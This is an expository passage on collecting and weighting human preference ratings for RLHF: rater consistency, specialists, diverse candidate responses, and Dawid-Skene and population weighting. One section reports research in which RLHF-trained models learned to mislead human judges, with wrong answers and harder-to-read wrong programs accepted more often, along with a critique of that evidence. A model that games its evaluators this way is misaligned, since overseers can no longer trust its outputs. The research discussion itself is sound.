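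The researchers classified the cases by judgement, partly according to whether they thought anyone could have a stable preference about the content. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk counted as non-attitudes, but the method made that result likely. Some of the scores may also have a simpler explanation, because PRISM participants often rated several replies together, and a plain greeting might look better beside a bad reply than beside a good one. The researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, so the table can't show how common each type is among ratings in general.

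Ghafouri and colleagues propose four ways to check whether a rater is consistent. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the responses, or compare the rater's answers to different items about the same value. None of these would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", because that rater's answers would be consistent. The developer would have to find the misunderstanding by interviewing raters or comparing how different groups interpret the question.

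To test the effect of rewording prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people recruited through Prolific each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The researchers picked out three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

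That rater was almost certainly not judging the underlying danger. But the first wording also scored 15 points higher on average, so some people may have had a reason to find it worse. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and another of the three pairs matched two different questions, one about the degrees Goldman Sachs executives usually hold and one about its chief executive's education.

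### What the filtering changed

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked how removing inconsistent raters would change judgements of harm. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so they used a different measure. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

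inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the same rater's scores in random sets of prompts

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts on the same theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means the scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

Raters with lower ratios judged prompts more harmful. The half with the lowest ratios gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

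The researchers also simulated small rating teams by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and recording whether most of them scored it above 50. They report that filtering flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points.

Their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. Compared with teams drawn from all raters, teams drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Teams drawn only from the less consistent half differed on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two, but a developer that filtered out inconsistent raters would see only the first change. The 13 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

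A change in 11% of verdicts could still matter for a safety model. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where a small shift in the ratings can reverse the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues did not report how many verdicts would change if they dropped a random half of the raters. They also did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

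### Noise or a viewpoint?

The inconsistency ratio can make careful judgement look like noise. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to include prompts ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, so a careful rater should often score prompts on the same theme differently.

Suppose two people rate five prompts about self-harm. One distinguishes requests for help from requests for methods, and gives scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The other considers the whole subject dangerous, and gives 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. If each rater's scores have a variance of 900 in random sets of prompts, dividing the variance of these five scores by 900 gives ratios of 1.11 and 0.07. Although neither rater has contradicted themselves, the filter would remove the first and keep the second, raising the average harm score from 70 to 90.

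This could explain why "consistent" raters were stricter, but so could noise. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50, so they will look lenient if other people score most prompts above 50. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency can't be ordinary symmetric noise because it skews towards lower harm scores, but careless answers on a scale with fixed ends can skew the same way.

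Before removing anyone, a developer could compare the two explanations by checking how these raters score harmless prompts. Raters who answer at random would score them higher than other people do, because their average stays near 50. Raters with a more permissive view would score them the same or lower.

Repeating items is a more direct test, because a careful rater should give roughly the same scores the second time, however widely those scores vary within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five people label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, so repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

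Repeating items still has limits as a check on raters, because someone who always picks the longer response without reading either would pass, and someone with a real but weak preference might fail. If two responses are almost equally good, a careful person may well choose differently on another day. It therefore makes sense to judge raters mainly on repeated items with a clear difference in quality, and to keep their ratings when they change their minds on close or contested items. A developer could also give inconsistent raters less weight instead of removing them.

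Checking the demographics of the people removed is useful but not sufficient. If a screening check removes 10% of one group and 30% of another, an evenly split pool becomes 56% to 44%. But in PluriHarms, none of the characteristics that Ghafouri and colleagues tested clearly predicted a high inconsistency ratio, so filtering on the ratio might remove many of the pool's more permissive members while leaving its mix of age, race and politics almost unchanged.

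The problem may also lie in the prompts. Their theme accounted for about half of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, while stable differences between raters accounted for only about a tenth. If most people give erratic scores on a theme, clearer instructions would probably help more than replacing the raters.

### Could distress change raters' answers?

A rater who passes every check at the start of a job can still judge replies differently after weeks of reading about abuse or suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, offer unconditional validation and take longer to move on to advice. They expect this to affect ratings on prompts about distress or loneliness much more than ratings on ordinary factual questions.

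The strain could come from upsetting preference tasks or carry over from content moderation, if the same workers do both. In one of their illustrations, 20% of labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than other raters to choose the validating reply. If raters would otherwise split evenly, the overall share choosing that reply rises from 50% to 53%, and the gap between the two replies' reward scores grows by 0.12. With the training strength used in the two-group example (β = 5), this raises the model's chance of giving the validating reply from 50% to about 65%.

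Nobody has tested this on preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely mainly on evidence about content moderators, whose work can be much more disturbing. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, but only 19 replied, and those who found the work hardest may have been less likely to answer.

Removing raters who disagree with their colleagues would not solve the problem if the whole team shifted together. The developer could detect such a shift by having raters judge the same items again and checking the direction of the changes as well as their size. If many raters move towards favouring replies that validate the user on the same items over several weeks, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The developer would still have to rule out other shared causes, such as a change in the instructions.

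## Assigning questions and responses to raters

After recruiting raters, a developer has to decide which questions each person judges and which responses they see. Raters who can't check an answer may reward the one that sounds right, and even those who can check it have to choose from the responses they are shown.

### When raters can't check an answer

Imagine two answers to a tax question, one correct but cautious and the other wrong but confident. Raters who know the rules prefer the correct answer 90% of the time. Everyone else goes by tone and prefers it only 30% of the time. If a share q of the comparisons comes from people who know the rules, the fraction favouring the correct answer is

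0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

The wrong answer gets the higher score whenever q is below one third. At q = 20%, raters prefer the correct answer in 42% of comparisons, and it scores 0.32 lower than the wrong one. With the training strength used in the two-group example (β = 5), the model would give the correct answer only 17% of the time.

Tone affects which errors people notice. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some responses assertive and others cautious. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves. Overall, the crowd workers marked fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers knew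 what effect they were looking for, so their labels are an imperfect standard.

Even errors that raters notice may have little effect on an overall rating. In a separate experiment with 900 responses, one group marked ten kinds of error and another gave each response a single quality score. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertive responses tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.68), though good responses may simply sound more assertive.

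*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to catch. One small model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers trained both with reinforcement learning, then had people judge answers from before and after training without telling them which was which.

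The 35 people who judged the reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question, and the passages were several thousand words long. Ten computer science and engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in share of answers approved | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
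|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 43%, 59% | 41%, 65% |
| Reading, reward model trained on votes from Arena | +9.4 points | 41%, 48% | 47%, 70% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31%, 46% | 30%, 48% |

The models' answers became barely more correct, if at all. Some wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote and were harder to read than before. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

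The reading results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the passages short during training. They estimate that this left 86–88% of the questions without enough text to answer them. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded.

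Chandna and colleagues re-ran the Arena version with a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. They didn't repeat the human tests or re-run the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing text. They don't dispute the general risk, which they say has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

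The original experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, but it illustrates what can happen when a judge lacks the information to check an answer. Giving raters the source document and enough time may help as much as finding better-qualified raters. The correct answers in the reading test came from small groups of people with no time limit, whereas qualified people with three minutes got over 40% of their judgements wrong even before training.

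### Specialist raters

To judge responses to some questions, raters need knowledge that they can't gain just by taking more time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of 40,476 comparisons that used a separate rater pool for each of four kinds of question. At least three people judged each comparison. The researchers then trained reward models from the same base model on different parts of the data. They tested these models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two sets of response pairs where one response is known to be better, so guessing would score about 50%.

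| Pool that supplied the training data | Extra entry requirement | Comparisons | Accuracy on code, RM-Bench | Accuracy on code, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 18,638 | 63.1% | 59.5% |
| Science and mathematics | Degree in a relevant subject | 4,918 | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| Code | Work experience in software engineering | 8,857 | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Languages other than English | Fluency | 8,063 | 66.8% | 59.5% |

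Expert raters are of limited use if the developer asks them to reward something other than what the tests measure. The reward model trained on the software engineers' labels judged code less accurately than the one trained on the scientists' labels. Wang and colleagues think this is because they asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests measure only correctness. Across all of RM-Bench, the model trained on the engineers' labels was right 94% of the time when the correct response was also longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52% of the time when the wrong response was longer or more heavily formatted.

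The pools of raters judged different questions, so the effect of the raters can't be separated from the effect of the questions. The JudgeBench scores also differ by multiples of about 2.4 points, which implies that there were only about 42 coding problems and that the gap between the scientists and the engineers is five problems.

Adding specialists seemed to help overall. A reward model trained on the general pool alone scored 69.7% on JudgeBench, and one trained on the general, science and code pools together scored 73.7%. But the second model was also trained on 74% more data and a wider range of questions. A fair test would have crowd raters and specialists label the same comparisons.

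Vendors may also matter. A different vendor supplied the multilingual pool, and the reward model trained on its labels was much less affected by response length. It chose a short correct response over a short wrong one 85% of the time, about as often as the model trained on the three English-language pools. When the wrong response was long, its accuracy fell to 78%, while the English-language model's fell to 60%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two vendors may have trained their raters to judge differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

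### Choosing whom to ask

A good software engineer may know nothing about medication doses. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that the reliability of a judgement depends both on who gives it and on which part of the task it concerns, whereas RLHF usually treats all judgements as equally reliable. The Bradley-Terry model can allow for this with one more number:

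P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(b × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here b is the rater's reliability. A rater with b = 0 is guessing, and one with a very high b almost always picks the better response. The usual formula sets b to 1 for everyone. A developer that wants to account for expertise would estimate a separate b for each rater on each subject.

Whether a specialist is worth the money depends on the question. The table compares illustrative raters by how much information one answer gives, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

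| Rater and question | Chance of being right | Cost | Information per answer | Information per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, either question | 95% | $10 | 0.71 bits | 0.071 bits |
| Crowd rater, easier question | 70% | $1 | 0.12 bits | 0.119 bits |
| Crowd rater, harder question | 55% | $1 | 0.007 bits | 0.007 bits |

Crowd raters are better value on the easier question, but the specialist is about ten times better value on the harder one. The calculation assumes that the developer knows how reliable the raters are and that they make mistakes independently. If most crowd raters are misled by the same confidently stated error, asking more of them only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

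*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proposes choosing the person whose next answer should most improve the estimate of the reward. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, add costs and plan several steps ahead. In their example, a program recommends conferences to a PhD student without knowing which types of paper the student will find useful. It can ask professors, who differ in reliability. The method works as follows:

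1. The program starts with a probability for each possible set of values, such as how useful each type of paper is and how common it is at each conference.
2. It considers every available action. It can recommend a conference, which benefits the student by an amount the program can't see, or ask a particular professor to compare two types of paper, which uses up a turn and may cost money.
3. It simulates many possible futures after each action and estimates the total benefit minus the costs.
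4. It takes the action with the best estimate and updates its probabilities, allowing for the reliability of whoever answered.
5. It repeats the process, so it can go back to asking questions later if it is still unsure.

An answer is therefore worth paying for only if it is likely to improve later decisions by more than it costs.

The most reliable professor isn't always the best one to ask. Suppose benchmark papers are worth 5 to the student and theory papers 1, but the program doesn't know whether application papers are worth 8 or 6. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. If application papers are worth 8, the first conference is better, with an average value per paper of 6.6 compared with 5.6. If they are worth 6, the second is better, with an average of 5.2 compared with 5.0.

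A perfectly reliable professor would prefer application papers to benchmark papers in both cases, so their answer can't show which case is true. A professor with b = 0.5 would prefer application papers 82% of the time if those papers are worth 8 and 62% if they are worth 6, so how often the professor makes mistakes shows how large the difference in worth is. Estimating this takes many independent answers. A real person would remember their previous answer, so a developer would need to ask many people of similar reliability.

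Freedman and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated versions of the conference problem. It earned more benefit than a fixed schedule of asking first and recommending afterwards, and it did better when it could choose the professor than when one was assigned at random. These baselines were weak, however, because one of the three professors guessed at random, and the fixed schedule relied on another with b = 0.01, who would be right only about 52% of the time even when comparing papers worth 8 and 1.

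Consulting the professors in that simulation cost nothing. In a second simulation, about COVID-19 vaccines, the "teachers" were a $1.20 symptom survey, a $42 antigen test and a $62 laboratory test. The method identified the best vaccine with relatively few tests. Neither simulation used human raters or trained a language model, and both involved only three kinds of item. A language model's reward model has far too many possible settings to do the same calculation exactly, so a developer would have to approximate it.

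A developer also has to measure raters' reliability. Freedman and colleagues estimate it as log(P/(1 − P)), where P is how often a rater picks the better item in comparisons with a known answer. Someone who is right 90% of the time has an estimated reliability about 2.6 times that of someone who is right 70% of the time. The developer could test raters this way on each subject and send the hard questions to those who do well, without elaborate planning.

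The method assumes that all raters want the same thing and differ only in how accurately they report it. This is reasonable for checking a proof, but not for judging whether a reply about abortion is balanced, because a rater with different values would look unreliable. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased reliability estimates could lead a system to ask some groups too rarely. They suggest checking these estimates for demographic bias and setting fairness limits on how the system distributes questions.

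### Responses that raters never see

Even a diverse rater pool can't express a preference for a response it never sees, as in the earlier example of religious raters and secular replies. Suppose a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula adds w points to any response that affirms the user's faith. If neither candidate does so, or both do, w has no effect on r(A) − r(B), and the rater's choice gives no information about whether w should be positive or negative.

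Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied how often this happens. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four responses to each.

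One response was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose the other three to represent the two ends and the balanced middle of a value scale. For most prompts, they used one of two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

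People's choices varied widely within every country, and the five countries had similar distributions. The researchers had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

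Zhang and colleagues compared people with models by taking the lowest model score on each scale and counting how many people scored at least that high on both. Only 41% did. The figure leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama response (61% of choices in the US and 35% in India), so it doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers.

Leaving those choices out also makes each person's score noisy. An American who saw 20 prompts would typically have only five or six choices left across the two scales, so someone choosing at random could easily score far from the middle. Chance therefore explains some of the variation among people. The models' scores were averages over all the relevant prompts, so chance can't explain why so many models leaned the same way.

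### Asking for different responses

Developers usually produce a candidate set by sampling several responses independently from one or more models. If each response has probability p of expressing traditional values, the chance that a set of four includes at least one such response is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

On average, 15% of the models' sets did, which corresponds to a p of about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 independent responses for a 60% chance of including one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably help, because differently worded responses can express the same values.

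Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. To do this, they prompted a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither value.

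They then tested whether this changed what a model could learn. They built three datasets from the opening prompts in PRISM, each with up to four responses per prompt. GPT-4o, not a person, picked the response that best expressed a chosen value. The researchers trained two Llama models on each dataset and had GPT-4o judge how often the trained model expressed the value better than the original. A score of 50% means no change. The table shows the results for the larger model after DPO.

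| Value that GPT-4o favoured | Independent responses from one model | PRISM's responses from 21 models | Deliberately different responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Asking one model for varied responses did better than sampling 21 models independently. Zhang and colleagues summarise the win rates after fine-tuning on the varied responses as around 70–90%, although individual results ranged from 55% to 96%. Showing a model ten examples of preferred responses, without training it, worked less well and moved the smaller model away from survival values, with a win rate of 43%.

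GPT-4o's labels are a useful control because the preference was the same in all three datasets and only the responses changed. When two responses tied for best, the researchers picked one arbitrarily, so a set of four similar responses could produce an uninformative label. But GPT-4o also graded the trained models, so the results show that the models learned GPT-4o's version of traditional or survival values. People who hold those values might not prefer the new answers.

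Responses written to represent a value can also be worse answers. Someone who wants help planning a wedding may prefer a practical reply to one that emphasises tradition, and respondents in the US survey chose the default answer more often than the three curated ones combined. The researchers also tested only two value scales. They acknowledge that their evidence for the remedy is therefore weaker than their evidence for the problem, since a method that helps with these values may not help with every kind of preference.

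### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately different responses and one default. From the second turn on, they wrote their own prompts and saw four deliberately different responses. The researchers told them to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

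The raters were less representative than the survey participants. All of them needed some English, even to judge responses in Hindi or Portuguese, because they had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The dataset includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not education. About 41% of the Americans in that subset had at least started a graduate degree.

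Varied responses can't make up for gaps in the rater pool, because raters won't choose a kind of response that none of them wants. Expert raters are also limited by the quality of the responses they see. A mathematician shown two wrong proofs can only choose the less bad one, which may teach the reward model to favour proofs that are neater but still wrong.

Developers can find missing responses by letting raters reject the whole set. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference had this option, but Wang and colleagues removed every comparison in which anyone used it. A developer could instead treat those rejections as a sign that it needs to generate more responses. In a small study before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues asked about 200 people in each country to describe the answer they wanted if none of the candidates suited them. A developer could do the same with a sample of its prompts,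 then use the descriptions to write new candidates for the full pool of raters to judge.

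## Setting the weight of each rater

The standard training loss counts every comparison equally, so raters who supply more comparisons have more influence. A developer might change this to improve reliability, by giving more weight to more accurate raters, or to improve representation, by giving more weight to raters from groups whose share of the labels is smaller than their share of the target population. Both adjustments multiply each comparison's loss by a number, but one can raise a rater's weight while the other lowers it.

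### What accuracy is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the developer knows how often each rater is right. If the raters make their errors independently, the rule most likely to find the correct answer is a weighted vote. A rater who is right with probability p gets

weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The weight is the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right, which is why *Towards Group Learning* (2022) calls the method the log-odds rule.

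A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41. If the 90% rater chooses A and five 60% raters choose B, the weighted vote favours A by 2.20 to 2.03, whereas an unweighted vote would favour B by five to one. The single rater should win because their vote multiplies the odds of A by 9, while the five votes for B together multiply the odds of B by 1.5⁵, or 7.6. A sixth 60% rater voting for B would reverse the result.

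A rater who is right exactly half the time gets no weight. Below 50% the weight is negative, so a vote for A counts as evidence for B. That is useful if someone has misread the instructions and is using the scale backwards.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers rarely know how accurate their raters are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with patient records, which contain errors even though nobody has the true answers to check them against. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together:

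1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often their labels match those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible label, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Re-estimate each rater's accuracy using these probabilities. If a label has a 70% chance of being correct, a rater who chose it gets 0.7 of a correct answer.
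5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three raters judge the same 400 comparisons and all agree on 227 of them. On each of the rest, one rater disagrees with the other two.

| Rater | Times this rater disagreed with both others | Accuracy against the majority vote | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 45 | 89% | 85% |
| 3 | 99 | 75% | 70% |

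The majority vote counts rater 1 as wrong on all 29 comparisons. By the end, the method gives rater 1 a 59% chance of being right on them, because the two raters on the other side disagree with everyone else more often.

This example gives each rater a single accuracy. The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer. The method can therefore detect a rater who declares too many ties, for instance.

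*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters, two of them adversarial, on a task with checkable answers. With three labels per item, majority voting and a reliability-weighted vote both recovered 81.2% of the true labels, while Dawid-Skene recovered 88.2%. Dawid-Skene's lead fell to 3.0–3.5 points without the adversarial raters. It grew to about 9–11 points when raters missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms, because the two voting rules couldn't represent that pattern.

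Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid-Skene to preference comparisons in which raters could choose A, B or a tie. They dropped the comparisons that the method classified as ties and gave the rest more weight when reliable raters agreed. A unanimous comparison counted about 1.8 times as much as an evenly split one.

Their main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, with and without the new labels and weights. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of responses to everyday instructions, the new labels and weights raised the model's length-corrected win rate against an older GPT-4 model from 35.6% to 38.3%. On a harder test, Llama's score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some other training methods produced larger gains.

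Part of the improvement may come from removing close comparisons, since the share of comparisons treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Dropping the comparisons in which raters had said they were least confident brought the first win rate only to 36.1%, but Huang and colleagues did not test dropping those on which raters were most divided. The model also improved with HelpSteer2, but that dataset has no rater IDs, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were a person. This result is therefore weak evidence that identifying reliable people caused the improvement.

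### Consistency in preference comparisons

A rater may be nearly always right about an obvious difference between two responses and barely better than chance on a close pair. One accuracy figure can't describe this. The usual alternative is the reliability number that Freedman and colleagues used when choosing whom to ask, estimated here for each rater i:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = σ(β_i × (r(A) − r(B)))

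The consistency parameter β_i measures how closely a rater's choices follow the shared scores. It is separate from β, the training strength in the two-group example. If A scores 1 point higher than B, a rater with β_i = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with β_i = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. On close pairs, the information in a comparison grows with the square of β_i, so one comparison from the first rater gives about as much information as 16 from the second.

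A developer can fit the model by improving the scores while holding the consistency parameters fixed, then improving the parameters while holding the scores fixed, and repeating. Doubling every β_i and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average β_i to 1.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) predict each rater's consistency from attributes such as age or gender, instead of estimating it separately for each person. The model can therefore estimate consistency for a rater with no previous labels. But it has only one reward function, so if older raters have different preferences from everyone else, it can only represent the difference as older raters being less consistent.

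The risk is greater when β_i can be negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that use negative values to reverse the labels of raters who systematically choose the worse response. This can correct for sabotage but can also reverse a sincere preference. In the two-group example, group 1 chose A 80% of the time and group 2 chose it 10% of the time. If group 1 has a consistency of 1, the best-fitting value for group 2 on that pair is −1.6. Each group 2 vote for B would then raise A's score.

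*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison instead of each rater. The method keeps a label with a weight of 1, ignores one with a weight of 0.5, and partly or fully reverses one with a weight below 0.5. It relies on most comparisons being reliable and adjusts the minority that don't fit, which could include both careless errors and sincere minority preferences.

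A low β_i can therefore mean several things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* considers the argument that richer noise models, including those with parameters for each rater, could handle inconsistent answers. It replies that someone with no preference needs different treatment from someone whose preference depends on the wording, even if both look equally noisy.

### Raters with few labels

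All these estimates are unreliable for raters who have given only a few labels. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues traced the lowest reliability scores mainly to raters who had labelled very few comparisons.

Shrinkage reduces this problem by moving each rater's estimate towards the group average:

shrunken estimate = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × group average

ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between raters, and V is the variance of the rater's own estimate due to chance. V falls as the rater gives more labels, so ω rises towards 1 and the estimate depends more on the rater's own record.

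Suppose raters average 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between them, and a new rater gets two out of five test questions right. That score of 40% alone would give them a negative log-odds weight. If we estimate the chance variation V from the group's accuracy, it is 0.8 × 0.2/5 = 0.032, and ω is 0.24. The shrunken estimate is then 70%, which gives a weight of +0.87. If the rater had got 40 out of 100 right, ω would be 0.86 and the estimate 46%.

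*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage to how people use a rating scale. It fits a straight line that converts a reward model's score into the score a particular person would give, then shrinks the line's slope and intercept towards the average. This doesn't change how much each rater counts. Raj tested the method on held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants, given on a 100-point scale.

| How the reward model's score was converted | Typical error, in points |
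|---|---|
| No conversion for individual raters or the group | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.7 |
| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.3 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% compared with using one line for all raters. Most of this improvement came from learning how generous each rater was, since shrinking only the starting level reduced the error by 7.5%. The improvement from PEBS fell to 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations instead of individual ratings.

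PEBS did not improve predictions of which response a person would prefer. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% both with PEBS and with one line for everyone. It had to be the same because a line with a positive slope keeps the responses in the same order. PEBS may still help when a training method uses the size of the score gap. Raj reports that relabelling comparisons with the corrected scores and retraining two models improved accuracy on new people's choices by 9 and 13 points, though the 9-point gain came from a single training run.

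There were several failures:

- With about three ratings per person, PEBS was worse than using one line for everyone. It became better at five, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 just to break even.
- It made predictions worse for 28% of raters. People with few ratings and unusual habits are at particular risk, because shrinkage pulls them strongly towards the average.
- On MultiPref, where people chose from a five-point preference scale, Raj's formula forecast an 18% improvement but the actual figure was 0.5%.
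- In a test on HelpSteer2's coherence scores, the error rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. It fell by 42% with Phi-3-medium, and the result for Mistral-Small was inconclusive.

The last test provides little evidence about differences between people, because Raj treated the five qualities scored in HelpSteer2 as five raters. In the two models that failed, the predicted coherence scores were close together, which may have left too little information to fit a useful line.

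To test whether demographics could replace individual estimates, Raj also compared raters' age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency with their slopes and starting levels. Only the link between gender and starting level remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. A developer therefore can't infer how someone uses the scale from their demographics. The test doesn't show whether demographic groups prefer different responses, because two people can use the scale identically and still disagree about which response is better.

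### Weighting by population share

Post-stratification, as in HUMAINE's leaderboard, reweights groups in a sample to match their shares of the target population. Each comparison from group g gets

weight = group g's share of the target population / group g's share of the comparisons

If group 1 supplies 70% of the comparisons but makes up half the target population, its comparisons get a weight of 0.71 and group 2's get 1.67. In the two-group example, this weighting lowers the fraction favouring A from 0.59 to the target population's 0.45.

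The cost is more variance, because the result depends heavily on a few people. If everyone gives the same number of labels, a standard approximation for the number of equally weighted raters that would be as precise is

effective number of raters = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The table shows the result for 100 raters when a group makes up 40% of the target population.

| Members of the group among 100 raters | Weight of each member | Effective number of raters |
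|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 2 | 80 |
| 10 | 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 |

Reweighting raters to correct a moderate imbalance adds fairly little variance. If a group given 40% of the total weight has only two members, however, those two people's habits determine 40% of the result. A developer can cap the weights to reduce the variance, but some of the composition bias remains. Recruiting more members of the group is better if time and money allow.

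Post-stratification also assumes that the members of each group who took part resemble those who didn't. Weighting can't correct for a characteristic that the developer never recorded, or recover the views of a group with no raters.

### When reliability and representation conflict

Suppose 20 of 100 raters hold a minority view on 30% of items and agree with everyone else on the rest. All 100 are equally careful and report their own view correctly 95% of the time. The developer doesn't know this and measures each rater's accuracy against the majority label.

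The other 80 raters appear 95% accurate. The minority raters match the majority label 95% of the time on the 70% of items where everyone agrees, but only 5% of the time on the contested items, when they make a mistake. Their apparent accuracy is therefore

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%

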